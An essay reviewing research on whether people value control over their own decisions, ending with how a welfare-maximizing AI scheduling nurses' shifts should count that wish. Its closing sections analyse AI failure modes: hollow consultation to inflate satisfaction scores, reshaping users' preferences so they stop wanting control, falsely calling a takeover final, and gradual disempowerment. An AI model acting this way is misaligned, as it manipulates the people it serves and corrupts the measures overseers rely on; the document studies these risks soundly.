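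Working-class Americans also seem to pay more attention to what others want. Na (2016), in *Social Class Differences in Consumer Choices*, found that they adjusted their choices to other people's preferences, while middle-class Americans misremembered or misjudged those preferences to fit their own choices. A short exercise that prompted people to think of themselves as more independent or more connected to others changed their choices accordingly, whatever their class, so these habits are unlikely to be fixed traits.

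Someone who accepts the replacement pen may not care about choosing, or may have learned not to make a fuss. A pen is also a small thing to lose. When the choice was about investments, Dykstra and colleagues found almost no difference by education. Participants who were new to the problems gave up control 55% of the time if they had no college degree and 56% if they had one. Other people expected those without degrees to give up control more often, by 7 percentage points. The participants were online workers in the United States, who may differ less by class than the population does, but the result is still a reason not to assume that less educated people would rather not choose.

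### Effective police and fair police

Tyler developed his theory of legitimacy in Chicago. But in Ghana, Justice Tankebe found that people's willingness to cooperate with the police depended more on how effective they thought the police were against crime than on how fairly they thought the police treated people. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of procedural justice and legitimacy in policing* (Chan, Bradford and Stott, 2023) reports a similar conclusion from research in South Africa, that fair treatment could matter less there than judgments about effectiveness.

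The instrumental view explains this easily. A shopkeeper who has been robbed three times may forgive a rude officer who catches the thieves. The relational model can also explain it. Colonial rulers set up Ghana's police to control the population, so people may not see officers as representing a group they belong to, and may care less about what an officer's manner implies about their standing.

Across the studies they pooled, Chan and colleagues found that perceived fairness and legitimacy were more closely related in countries with higher scores on the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy (p = 0.013). A country's level of democracy made no significant difference, which counts slightly against the idea that people learn to expect a say by living under institutions that give them one.

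The relation was also stronger in samples with a lower average age (p = 0.050), but did not detectably differ by gender or ethnicity. Because these are five tests of the same correlation, a cautious threshold for ruling out chance is p < 0.01, which neither result quite meets. Most of the studies come from Western democracies, and questionnaires written for them may work less well elsewhere. A badly translated question would weaken the correlation even if people in poorer countries cared just as much about fairness.

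Even if the difference is real, it concerns what makes people accept the police, not what they want from them. The shopkeeper might judge the police mainly on effectiveness and still want the officer to listen.

### Who wants to choose

Within a country, psychologists' usual questionnaires don't identify the people who will pay to choose. Freundt and colleagues used five, and the most relevant measures how much people want control. People who scored one standard deviation higher on it would pay only 0.06 standard deviations more to choose, and half that after adjustment for age, income and other characteristics. Before adjustment, the top of the 95% confidence interval is only about 0.12.

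People's answers were consistent across the questionnaires, so random answers can't be the whole problem. Self-descriptions also tend to predict choices about real money poorly in other areas of economics.

Freundt and colleagues found that men would pay more than women to choose for themselves, and that people who said they liked taking risks would pay more than cautious people. Other personal characteristics explained little. The result on risk is surprising if people keep a choice to protect themselves. Leaving the choice to someone else adds uncertainty, if anything, so cautious people should pay the most to avoid it.

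Age was the only characteristic that made a difference in both main versions of Dykstra and colleagues' experiment. When the problems were new to them, participants under 33 gave up control 62% of the time, compared with 52% for older participants. When their earlier picks counted, so that keeping control took little thought, the figures were 34% and 30%. Other people predicted the age difference fairly accurately, but they greatly overestimated how much more willing than men women would be to give up control. They also expected Democrats to give up control more often than Republicans in both versions, but the difference was significant in only one.

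Younger people were more willing than older people to let someone else choose their investments, while their views of the police may depend more on fair treatment. These findings come from different people and very different situations, but they don't conflict, because a person can be glad to leave a tedious decision to someone else and still be angry with an officer who won't let her speak.

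## Whether people stop wanting control after they lose it

In Snibbe and Markus's study, less educated participants didn't mind when an experimenter swapped the pen they had chosen. They may never have cared much about choosing, or they may have stopped caring after years of having few choices. If they stopped caring for that reason, their indifference isn't evidence that having few choices does no harm.

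Suppose the nurses on Mara's ward filled in their own roster until the hospital permanently gave the job to their manager. At first Mara is furious. A year later she is no longer angry, but she would still take the roster back if offered. After five years she might not even want it, although she sleeps worse and sees less of her children than she would if she chose her own shifts. A researcher who asked her at that point only how she felt about the change, or whether she wanted to reverse it, would conclude that she had got over it and miss the harm that remained.

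### The fox and the grapes

The philosopher Jon Elster named his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Philosophers call a preference adaptive if, like the fox's, it has changed to fit what a person can get. Such preferences are a problem for measuring welfare by whether people get what they want. The fox no longer wants the grapes, so by that measure he loses nothing by going without them.

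Elster used the idea more narrowly, for changes in preference that people neither notice nor intend. He excluded people who deliberately train themselves to want less, as the Stoics advised. He also excluded changes that come from learning. Someone who has lived in both the city and the country may prefer the country because she knows what both are like. She won't change her mind just because a flat in the city becomes available, whereas the fox probably would want the grapes again if he could reach them.

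The economist Amartya Sen applied the idea to poverty. He argued that people who have been deprived all their lives may learn to be content with very little, and that this contentment hides how badly off they are. He cited a 1944 health survey in Singur, near Calcutta, a year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows, although widows were generally more deprived. Sen concluded that we should judge people's lives by what they can do and be, as well as by what they say about their lives.

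The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who showed no anger about their lack of clean water until a government programme encouraged them to see it as wrong. Her list of capabilities that every government should secure includes control over one's environment, which covers taking part in political decisions. She argues that people are entitled to this control whether or not they ask for it.

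Uma Narayan, another philosopher, objects that outsiders assume too quickly that people have adapted. A woman who seems to accept a restriction may dislike it but have good reasons to go along with it. Mara, for instance, might want control as much as ever but say she is happy with the roster because nurses who complain get the worst shifts.

### Resistance, passivity and reliance on authority

Jack Brehm's 1966 theory of reactance, one of several psychological theories about how people respond to losing control, predicts that they will want the lost freedom more than before. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) describes an early experiment in which participants rated a record as much more desirable once they learned that they couldn't choose it as a gift.

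The theory of learned helplessness predicts that people will stop trying. In 1967 Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave electric shocks to dogs. Some dogs could end the shocks by pressing a panel, while others received the same shocks but couldn't stop them. Later, all the dogs could escape new shocks by jumping over a low barrier. Most of the dogs that had been able to stop the earlier shocks jumped, but most of the others didn't. Since both groups had received the same earlier shocks, pain alone can't explain the difference.

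Seligman and Maier thought the powerless dogs had learned that nothing they did would help. In 2016, after decades of brain research, much of it in rats, they reversed this view. They concluded that passivity is the unlearned reaction to prolonged bad experiences, and that animals can learn they have control, which suppresses the passivity. If people work the same way, someone who has never had much control may be passive without having decided that trying is useless. Getting her to use her new choices may then help her more than telling her she has them.

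According to the theory of compensatory control, people who lack control want to believe that someone or something else, such as God or a strong government, has it. In experiments published in 2008, Aaron Kay and colleagues found that people who had just recalled an event they couldn't control believed more strongly in a God who controls the world. But when Kay and other researchers repeated this experiment in the United States and the Netherlands ten years later, they didn't find the effect.

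Becoming passive or relying on an authority doesn't show that the wish for control has gone. The helpless dogs presumably still wanted the shocks to stop. Someone who turns to a strong leader because her own life feels out of control might well prefer to run it herself if she thought she could.

### Restrictions that might not happen

Laurin and colleagues tested whether people's reactions depend on how certain the loss is. They told 76 undergraduates that, according to experts, lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read nothing more. Another read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third group read that the law would take effect if most government officials voted for it, which they probably would. All the students then rated how much they supported lower limits and how much the limits would annoy them.

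Students who read that a law was certain viewed lower limits more favourably than students who read about no law (p = 0.04), and students who read that it was uncertain viewed them less favourably (p = 0.06). Both effects were clearer among students who often drove in the city, and neither appeared among those who seldom drove.

The students might have inferred that a law facing no opposition must be a good one. To test this, a second experiment had 258 Americans read about a ban on using a phone while driving, either in the United States or in India. If people were only drawing conclusions about the quality of the law, certainty should have had about the same effect in both cases, but it affected only those reading about their own country. They said that using a phone in the car mattered less to them when the ban was certain and more when it was uncertain, even if they read that officials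 had only a small chance of rejecting it.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They're Stuck With*, Laurin explains that fighting a restriction is pointless when people can't change it, but wanting something more can motivate them to fight for it while they still have a chance. This suggests that Mara would want the roster back more if the hospital promised to review its decision after a year than if it ruled out any change. A survey of people who have no chance of getting control may also understate how much they would want it if they had a chance.

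The evidence is fairly thin, though. Each group had about 25 people in the first experiment and 32 in the second, and they answered shortly after reading about the law, so we don't know whether their views lasted. The experiments also measured how much people valued driving fast or using a phone, not whether they wanted a say in the law. Someone could decide that phone calls in the car don't matter and still resent a government that never consulted her. Laurin and colleagues doubt that people would rationalize every restriction that is certain to take effect, and give the example of a law under which the state arranges all marriages.

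People's reactions to a restriction also depend on how much they think about it. Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013), in *Response to restrictive policies*, found that people reacted favourably to restrictive policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or when something did but they had little mental capacity to spare. A tired nurse, for example, may accept a new roster system only because she hasn't thought about the control it takes away.

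People show a similar change of attitude toward real policies. Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, reports three field studies of opinions just before and just after a change took effect. San Franciscans became more favourable to a ban on plastic water bottles, Ontarians to restrictions on smoking, and Americans to Donald Trump's presidency. People had little time to learn how well each change worked, so their shift in opinion looks more like that of Elster's fox than like learning. Some may just have been relieved that the first few days were bearable.

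Approval can also rise after people gain a freedom. *Dreading Congestion Pricing*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that American support for abortion rights grew in the year after *Roe v. Wade*, while legalizing same-sex marriage changed attitudes less. This fits the argument in *Sour Grapes Sweet Lemons* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) that people come to like whatever they think is likely to happen. If so, they may adapt to gaining control as readily as to losing it.

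### Choices in a nursing home

Nursing homes are a good place to look for harm that people no longer complain about, because many residents have had almost everything decided for them for years. In *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged*, Langer and Rodin (1976) suspected that this lack of control was partly why residents were in such poor condition, and that giving them choices could reverse some of the damage.

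Langer and Rodin ran their experiment on two floors of a home in Connecticut. In a talk to residents on one floor, the administrator told them that they were responsible for themselves, let them make some choices and gave each a plant to look after. On the other floor, the administrator stressed that the staff were responsible for the residents, and the staff watered the plants. The residents who were given more responsibility became more alert and active. The World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* gives their average happiness as 6.31 a week before the talk and 6.65 three weeks after it, while on the other floor it fell from 5.99 to 5.84.

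Only 45 residents supplied these happiness scores, about half of those asked. Each treatment was given to only one floor, so a popular new nurse or a flu outbreak on either floor could also have produced the difference. Hall points out in *Hotels and houseplants* that one floor may also have already had healthier residents or better staff. A later trial, reported in *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence and Self-Esteem*, found similar benefits, but with only 14 residents in each group.

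The experiment became famous for its follow-up. Eighteen months later, 7 of the 47 residents in the responsibility group had died, compared with 13 of the 44 in the other group. Rodin and Langer first reported this difference as highly significant, then published a correction. The psychologist Christopher Green (2014) notes that the corrected p-value is 0.08. Hall concludes that there was no true effect on deaths, but the study is too small to establish that either. The odds of dying were 2.4 times as high in the other group, with a 95% confidence interval from slightly lower odds to odds almost seven times as high.

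Richard Schulz's experiment with 40 residents of a retirement home suggests that giving people control and then taking it away may be worse than never giving it. College students visited three groups of ten residents. The first group decided when the visits happened and how long they lasted, the second had no say but knew when to expect them, and the third got visits at random. The remaining ten residents got no visits. After about two months, the residents who controlled or could predict their visits were healthier and happier than the others.

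Schulz and Barbara Hanusa reported in 1978 that after the visits stopped, the residents who had benefited declined sharply, while the others stayed much the same. Losing the company can't fully explain the decline, because the residents who got random visits lost it too. But residents who could only predict their visits fared about the same as those who controlled them, both at first and later, so the benefit may have come from having something to look forward to. Schulz and Hanusa thought Langer and Rodin's residents kept their gains because the administrator had encouraged them to rely on themselves rather than on visitors who would leave.

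Despite their weaknesses, these experiments are some of the most direct evidence that lacking control can keep harming people who have long lived without it, as Deci and Ryan would expect. They don't show whether the residents had stopped wanting control, because the published results cover how residents fared but not what they wanted beforehand.

### Learning to like democracy

If people come to like whatever they have, support for democracy should grow the longer they live under it. In 2015, Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln and Matthias Schündeln found that it does, using 380,000 survey responses from 104 countries. According to Goethe University Frankfurt's *Love for democracy takes time*, about 8.5 more years of democracy were associated with the same increase in support as having a secondary rather than a primary education. Fuchs-Schündeln said the effect was general, so autocracies also gain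 support over time.

In *(Successful) Democracies Breed Their Own Support*, Acemoglu, Ajzenman and colleagues (2024) reach a different conclusion about autocracies. They used surveys of around 560,000 people in 110 countries and compared age groups in the same country by how long they had lived under democracy. Ten more years of democracy raised support for it by about 4% of a standard deviation. At that rate, 50 years would add only about a fifth of a standard deviation.

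Almost all of this effect came from democracies that had done well, for instance in economic growth, keeping the peace or controlling corruption. Living under an unsuccessful democracy didn't significantly increase support for democracy, and Acemoglu and colleagues found little evidence that successful autocracies win people over in the same way. To check that social change wasn't driving both democracy and opinion, they tested whether a country's democratic history before a person's birth affected that person's views, and it didn't. They found similar results among immigrants, whose experience of democracy depended on where they came from and how old they were when they moved.

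The two teams can disagree about autocracy partly because, among people of the same age, more years under one system mean fewer under the other. A 40-year-old who has lived under democracy for ten years has lived under autocracy for the other 30. If she supports democracy less than a 40-year-old who has had 20 years of it, she may have got used to autocracy or had less time to see democracy work. Separating successful governments from unsuccessful ones helps distinguish these explanations, because familiarity alone should build support for both kinds of government.

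Acemoglu and colleagues' results therefore look more like learning than like sour grapes. People seem to learn that democracy produces good outcomes, which gives it instrumental value. The surveys also asked how good various systems are, such as rule by the army, by experts or by a strong leader who can ignore parliament. Someone can think democracy works better than all of these and still have little wish to take part in it.

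### Uncensored internet for students in Beijing

In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) tested what happens when people gain a freedom they have long lived without. They recruited about 1,800 students at two universities in Beijing and gave some of them free access for 18 months to software that bypassed China's internet censorship. Only 55% of students who were given just the software activated it, whereas 86% of students who won a free account with a Chinese video service activated the account. The students with the software spent almost no time on foreign news sites.

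Other students got the software along with four months of encouragement. For the first two months, newsletters described blocked sites and how differently they reported the news. This had little effect. For the next two months, students could earn $2.50 for each of four quizzes by finding the answer on the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. They began to read it, and after the quizzes stopped they still read it for an average of 3.4 minutes a week more than students who got only the software. That difference is about a quarter of the 12.9 minutes a week that paying American subscribers averaged on the newspaper's website.

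By the end, the encouraged students were also willing to pay 34% more for uncensored access, and 23% of them renewed it with their own money. They became more sceptical of the government and more likely to demand changes in Chinese institutions.

Chen and Yang conclude that students had underestimated the value of uncensored news. Fear of the government doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle, since a $2.50 payment would hardly have overcome it. But the experiment left out 331 students who already used such software, so it missed many of those who most wanted access. About a quarter of participants also dropped out before the final survey, although they seem similar to those who stayed.

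Many of these students had never regularly read an uncensored newspaper, so their low initial interest may have come from not knowing what they were missing. That isn't quite sour grapes, because Elster's fox knows what grapes are. When the government blocked *The Economist* during the experiment, some students noticed and spent more time reading it. So the same students could ignore sites blocked for years yet resist a new block, as reactance theory would predict. People who have never had a say in decisions could also undervalue it because they don't know what they're missing, though having a say isn't the same as having access to news.

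### How to recognize an adapted wish

A weak wish for control is probably adaptive if it shrank because people lost control, returns when they regain it, and hides a harm that regaining control relieves. No study described here shows all three. Laurin and colleagues show that the wish can shrink, but only over the time it takes to answer a questionnaire. Chen and Yang show that students' interest grew with experience, but these students had grown up with censorship, so there was no earlier wish to compare it with. Nursing home residents seemed to do better with more control, but nobody had measured whether they wanted it.

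A strong wish for control can also mislead. Mara may insist on choosing her own shifts because she has always done so, even if she would be just as well off with a good manager choosing them. To test this, she would have to let him choose them for long enough to get used to it. If she then didn't want the choice back, her earlier wish might have been a habit, or she might have stopped wanting the choice because she no longer had it. Her satisfaction alone wouldn't show which, especially as people also seem to get used to gaining control, as the newly self-employed do. It would help to know how well she slept and whether the shifts suited her family.

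In a better test, every nurse would work for a year under each system, in random order, and then choose which to keep. If most nurses preferred to choose their own shifts, regardless of which system they had used last, adaptation would be an unlikely explanation. If they tended to prefer the system they had just used, their answers would mainly reflect what they were used to.

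## How an AI that maximizes welfare should count the wish for control

Nobody has run such a trial, so anyone who wants to make nurses better off has to act without knowing how much of their wish for control is habit. Suppose the hospital gives the roster to an AI that aims only at the nurses' welfare and picks better shifts than they would pick for themselves. Mara would still rather choose her own. Whether the AI should let her depends partly on what welfare is.

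If welfare is how people feel, Mara's wish matters only through her feelings. The AI would weigh the pleasure of better shifts against her annoyance at not picking them, and it could remove the annoyance by letting her think she had picked them. If welfare is getting what one wants, this deception would not give Mara what she wants, because she wants to choose, not just to feel that she has chosen. Other theories list things that are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them, such as health or friendship. Freundt and colleagues quote John Stuart Mill, who in 1859 called liberty "one of the elements of wellbeing". If control over one's own life is one of these goods, Mara loses something when the AI takes over, even if she never notices.

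The theories also have different implications for people who dislike choosing. If welfare is getting what one wants, an AI that decides for them gives them a better outcome and spares them a task they dislike. If control is good in itself, they may be giving up something valuable, although someone who freely lets an AI set her work roster and can take the task back still seems to be in control of her own life.

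Life-satisfaction surveys are evidence mainly about the first theory, and payments for control are evidence mainly about the second. No experiment can show whether control belongs on the list.

### A worked example

If preferences are what count, the payments in Freundt and colleagues' lottery experiments give a rough estimate of how much people value choosing for themselves. Suppose a decision has stakes of 100 and the AI would improve its outcome by 8. Based on those payments, people who wanted to choose would value choosing at 14, which is more than the AI's improvement, and people who wanted to avoid choosing would value it at −9.

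| | Share of people | Value of choosing | AI takes every decision | Each person chooses whether to hand over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Want to choose** | 53.8% | +14 | 8 − 14 = −6 | 0 (keep the decision) |
| **Indifferent** | 19.1% | 0 | +8 | +8 |
| **Would rather not choose** | 27.1% | −9 | 8 + 9 = +17 | +17 |
| **Average** | | +5.1 | +2.9 | +6.1 |

If the AI takes every decision, people gain 2.9 on average, but more than half end up 6 worse off. An AI that considered only the average, and had to take either all the decisions or none, would take them all. If each person chooses whether to let the AI decide, nobody loses and the average gain is 6.1.

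The right to refuse matters most when the AI is only somewhat better than people. If $g$ is the improvement it offers, then for any $g$ between 0 and 14, letting people choose beats taking every decision by

$$0.538 \times (14 - g)$$

When $g$ is 8, this is 3.2. Once $g$ passes 14, even the people who like choosing do better by handing over the choice, so both policies give the same result.

The example assumes that everyone in a group is identical, which understates the case for letting people choose. Among people willing to pay to choose, the average payment was 184 points but the median was 136, so a few people who value choosing highly pull up the average. If half the group valued choosing at 4 and half at 24, having the AI take every decision would still yield 2.9, but letting people choose would yield 7.2, because those who valued choosing at 4 would now hand their decisions to the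 AI.

The figures also come from small lotteries, and the wish for control may not grow in proportion to the stakes. If the stakes were 1,000, the AI's improvement were 80 and choosing were still worth only 14, everyone should let the AI decide. But the experiments measured the value of one more choice to people who already had many others. Losing every choice could therefore be far worse than multiplying the value of one choice by the number lost would suggest.

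Participants who gave up the choice left it to another person, not an AI. When a coin would decide, 46.7% would pay about 11% of the lottery's value to choose, and 31.3% would pay about 9% not to. With those figures, an AI taking every decision yields 5.6 and letting people choose yields 7.1. An AI differs from a coin because it does choose. But Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf found that people hand decisions to an AI more readily than to a person, so the true values could lie between those for a person and those for a coin.

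Finally, the example assumes that being asked doesn't lower people's welfare. If the time or worry lowered it by more than 3.2 on average, the AI would do more good by deciding without asking. Freundt and colleagues' caution about offers also applies to the loss of 6. If people mind losing a choice mainly when someone offers to take it, that figure is too high for an AI that never offers.

### Four policies

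The simplest policy is to count the wish for control like any other wish. An AI that gives weight to Mara's wish for a free Saturday would need a special reason to ignore her wish to choose which Saturday, especially if she would pay for both. Under this policy, the AI would also respect the wishes of people who would rather not choose. The weakness is that it would count people's current wishes even when they rest on mistakes, or when the wish for control has weakened after years without it.

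An AI could instead count only the part of the wish that would remain if the person were informed and had thought it over. Mara may insist on choosing because she thinks the AI forgets her childcare times. If she saw its record and lost interest in choosing, her wish was about which shifts she got. Information can also strengthen a wish, as it did for the Beijing students who came to value uncensored news. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe this approach as judging everything by a "privileged" set of preferences. They object that somebody first has to decide which preferences are right.

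Acting on a person's wish can also backfire, as in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that served his ambition would push him into a life he then wanted to leave. A nurse who sincerely wants to run the whole ward's roster could also end up hating the task.

There is a reasonable case for discounting the wish as an error. It may be a habit carried over from decisions where choosing brings better results, and the typical participant in Freundt and colleagues' experiments would pay almost nothing to choose. If the first group's 14 is pure error, an AI that takes every decision leaves people 10.4 better off on average, and letting them choose loses 4.3 of that gain.

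But the AI would have to be fairly sure. If $q$ is the probability that the wish is an error, taking a decision from someone in the first group is worth

$$8 - 14(1 - q)$$

on average, which is above zero only if $q$ is more than 43%. Freundt and colleagues' checks rule out much of the possible measurement error, but they don't rule out habit, so a careful AI shouldn't put $q$ close to 0 or to 1. It would also have to ask whether some of the people who avoid choosing are making a mistake. And an AI that has written off the wish has little reason to keep listening for evidence that it was wrong.

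The last policy treats control as a claim that no benefit can outweigh. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would help the patient. Under this policy, Mara can let the AI decide for her, but it may not take over her decisions just because she would be better off. The rule protects her when the AI is wrong about what is good for her, or when someone has tampered with its calculations. In the worked example, it gives the same 6.1 as letting each person choose. If the AI could improve her shifts by 50 but she didn't believe it, counting her wish for control at 14 would lead it to overrule her, whereas this policy would require it to persuade her or leave the decision to her.

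Such a claim can't cover everything, because Mara's shift helps determine Jonas's. At most she has a claim to a voice in the roster and to control over matters that are mainly her own. An AI that aims only at welfare can adopt this claim as a rule of thumb that tends to work out well. For the AI to treat the claim as binding in itself, its designers would have to give it a second aim.

### Asking without listening

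An AI can't observe welfare directly, so its designers have to give it something to measure, such as how satisfied people say they are. One easy way to raise that score is hollow consultation, which means asking people for their views without letting those views affect anything.

Lind, Kanfer and Earley's experiment suggests that an AI could make people feel fairly treated by listening to them, even if what they said never changed its decisions. Students in the experiment thought the procedure was fairer when they could speak, even if they spoke too late to change the decision. Cohen warned that employers could win workers' loyalty by giving them a limited say, and the warning applies more strongly to an AI because it can listen with almost no effort. It could interview every nurse in a hospital each month and explain each refusal in a warm, well-informed message. Nurses who each talk to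 the AI alone may also take longer to notice that nothing changes than nurses who talk in a staff meeting.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people remain numerous, prosperous and formally in charge but have lost all real influence. Satisfaction surveys might not detect this loss.

The hospital could test whether nurses' comments affect the roster. For a random sample of nurses, the AI would draw up the roster with and without the nurse's comments, and an auditor would count how often the two versions differed. If they almost never did, the consultation would be hollow, however highly the nurses rated it. Some differences wouldn't prove that the AI was giving the comments proper weight, though, because it could learn to grant only trivial requests.

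### Making people stop wanting control

The AI could also raise its score by changing what people want. Carroll and colleagues analyse this with a model in which the AI's actions can alter a person's preferences. If $\theta_t$ is her state of mind at time $t$, $a_t$ is what the AI does and $R_{\theta_t}(a_t)$ is how she rates it at that moment, then an AI that maximizes her satisfaction as she goes along maximizes

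$$\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(a_t)$$

The sum includes no penalty for changing a person's preferences, $\theta_t$. In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. An AI that maximizes the sum will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

The same can happen with control. Suppose the AI takes over Mara's shifts, and she loses 6 points of satisfaction a month for ten months, until she stops wanting to choose them. After that she gains 8 a month. Her total is −60 after ten months, becomes positive in the eighteenth month, and reaches 52 after two years. An AI that maximized her satisfaction over one year would leave her shifts alone, while one that maximized it over two years would take them over.

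If welfare is felt experience, the second AI may be doing nothing wrong, because Mara ends up more content. But she would have objected at the start. And if Deci and Ryan are right that people need autonomy whether or not they ask for it, the lack of control may be harming her in ways her ratings don't reflect.

Shortening the AI's horizon doesn't solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which a short-sighted AI would use because it gets a click now and disappoints the user only later. Serving only a person's original wishes creates another problem. If Mara first asked the AI to choose for her, the AI would have a reason to keep her from changing her mind. Carroll and colleagues also consider a very cautious rule, under which the AI acts only if every possible version of the person would rate the result at least as highly as no action. The Mara who wants control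 would then veto the takeover, but she might also veto a voluntary handover by her later self.

They compare eight such rules and find that each one either risks unwanted influence or stops the AI from doing much that is useful. They are still cautiously optimistic because, even without a theory of how to do it, people manage to help friends whose wishes change.

It is hard to say how much of this already happens. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, adopt moral judgments that weren't their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. In some, users asked dozens of times what to write to a partner and sent the chatbot's words unchanged.

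Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software. Clear signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018% of conversations. Some of these users said "it wasn't me" about a message they had sent. The true rate is probably higher, because people who regret a message don't always return to tell the chatbot.

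Users gave a thumbs-up to moderate and severe cases more often than to the average conversation. An AI trained to earn approval could therefore learn to encourage people to give up their judgment. But Sharma and colleagues point out that the ratings could also reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else, like the one more than a quarter of Freundt and colleagues' participants had. Sharma and colleagues treat deference as harmful only when it leads people away from the facts or their own values.

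The severity ratings came from other Claude models, whose ratings were within one level of human raters' over 95% of the time, a lenient standard on a four-level scale. The approval data come only from users who chose to give feedback. The research covers single conversations, so it can't show whether anyone's wish to decide for themselves weakened over time.

People could also lose influence without any AI trying to change them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well only because they needed people to take part. Hospital managers listen to nurses partly because the nurses could leave. If machines did the nursing, managers could ignore the nurses without consequence, and the nurses' voice would lose its instrumental value even if they valued it as much as ever. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such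 scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. People might also resist once they noticed the loss, as reactance theory predicts, but if it happened over decades, they would have no obvious moment to start.

### Whether a machine can confer standing

An AI isn't a member of the group whose regard matters in the relational model, so it isn't clear what Mara would learn about her standing from its courtesy. Unlike a manager who gives her ten minutes on a busy day, an AI that listens to everyone at once also gives up nothing for her sake.

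People seem to consider a procedure fairer when it includes a hearing, even before a machine. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) had 1,710 Americans read about a man who sought a refund for a camera, bail before a trial or a shorter prison sentence, and was always refused. Participants rated the procedure 0.47 points less fair on a seven-point scale when an algorithm decided than when a human did. A hearing raised the rating by 0.30 points, and reasoning that people could follow raised it by 0.31.

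In a second experiment, in which 5,086 people all read the bail case, a hearing added 0.36 points before a human judge and 0.23 before an algorithm. Chen and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two. But the estimated gain was also smaller for the algorithm in the first experiment, and a simple combination of both experiments suggests that a hearing before an algorithm adds about 0.17 points less (p ≈ 0.05). An algorithm may therefore provide some of the benefit of a hearing before a human judge, but perhaps not all of it. By the second experiment's estimates, an algorithm that holds a hearing and reasons clearly seems about as fair as a human judge who does neither.

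Chen and colleagues also asked participants how accurate and thorough the judge was, and whether John felt he had a voice. Doubts about accuracy and thoroughness explained more of the gap between human and machine judges than doubts about voice. If that is right, much of the objection to machine judges is instrumental and could fade as they improve. But the researchers didn't randomly assign participants' beliefs about accuracy, so something else could have influenced both ratings. Participants were also judging how a machine treated John, and people may be less forgiving when their own standing is in question.

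In an experiment reported in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026), 1,919 American job seekers each made eight choices between two hiring systems of a kind they might one day face. The systems differed in who decided, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and whether applicants could get an explanation, ask for a human from the start or have a human review a rejection.

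The right to a review made people about 16 percentage points more likely to pick a system, and this hardly changed with the AI's error rate. Suppose a review reverses half of the AI's wrongful rejections of qualified applicants. Out of every 100 qualified applicants, it would then help 5 if the error rate is 10% and 15 if the error rate is 30%. Someone who wants a right of appeal only to correct errors should therefore value it about three times as much in the second case.

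This is evidence against the simplest instrumental account, but other explanations remain. Wang and colleagues suggest that applicants may trust a review less when the system makes more mistakes. Participants would also produce this result if they just counted each system's attractive features without thinking about how those features interact. The choices were hypothetical, and reviews required no time or effort from applicants.

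Having a human make the final decision, with the AI only advising or screening, raised a system's chance of being picked by 27 percentage points. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% raised it by 28. On average, then, job seekers seem to weigh a human decision-maker against accuracy. This doesn't fit the idea that no benefit can outweigh control, though some individuals may see it that way.

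The results also don't show that a machine can give people standing, because the review and the opt-out both led to a human. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that explanations made an AI system for loan decisions seem fairer even to people it turned down, and that a chance to appeal also improved their opinion of it. But in another loan experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, adding a human supervisor didn't make the system seem fairer. People may care more about having a human who can change the decision than about having one who supervises the system.

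If so, Mara's standing may depend less on how politely the AI treats her than on what rights the hospital gives her to contest its decisions. A right to make the manager reconsider her shifts places a burden on the hospital, so it is better evidence of how the hospital regards her than any number of friendly messages.

### Why uncertainty favours arrangements people can reverse

The AI may not know whether Mara's wish for control is an error. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it is. If it is, she gains 8 from each decision the AI makes for her, and if it isn't, she loses 6. If the AI commits to making all of her next 100 decisions, she either gains 800 or loses 600, an average gain of 100. Leaving her alone gains her nothing, so an AI that considered only those two options would take over.

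But suppose the AI takes over only ten decisions and then finds out whether her wish for control was an error. If it was, the AI continues and she gains 800. If the wish was real, the AI hands the decisions back and she loses only 60. The average gain is 370. Most of the benefit comes from being able to stop, so a permanent takeover is a mistake even when the odds slightly favour it.

But the trial may change the wish it is meant to test. After ten decisions, Mara might say that she no longer wants to choose, because she has got used to not choosing. Carroll and colleagues similarly argue that if an AI is updated with people's latest preferences, those it has already influenced may ask for more of the same. If people respond more favorably to restrictions they think are certain, as Laurin and colleagues found, an AI that maximized reported satisfaction would have a reason to announce that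 its takeover was final.

For these reasons a right to take control back isn't enough, especially for a nurse who hasn't planned her own shifts for years. The hospital could let the AI's authority lapse every few months unless the nurses voted to renew it, and have them plan their own shifts for a month before each vote. Sharma and colleagues note that losing a skill doesn't always disempower people, since few of us need to steer by the stars now that we have satellite navigation. But people need the skill of making a decision if they are to take back control of it.

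It would also help to track how much influence people have now separately from how likely they are to lose it for good, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* does. A ward that has handed its roster to an AI for three months has little influence over it now, but runs little risk of losing that influence for good. The risk may be greater for a ward that still approves every roster but has nobody left who could draw one up.

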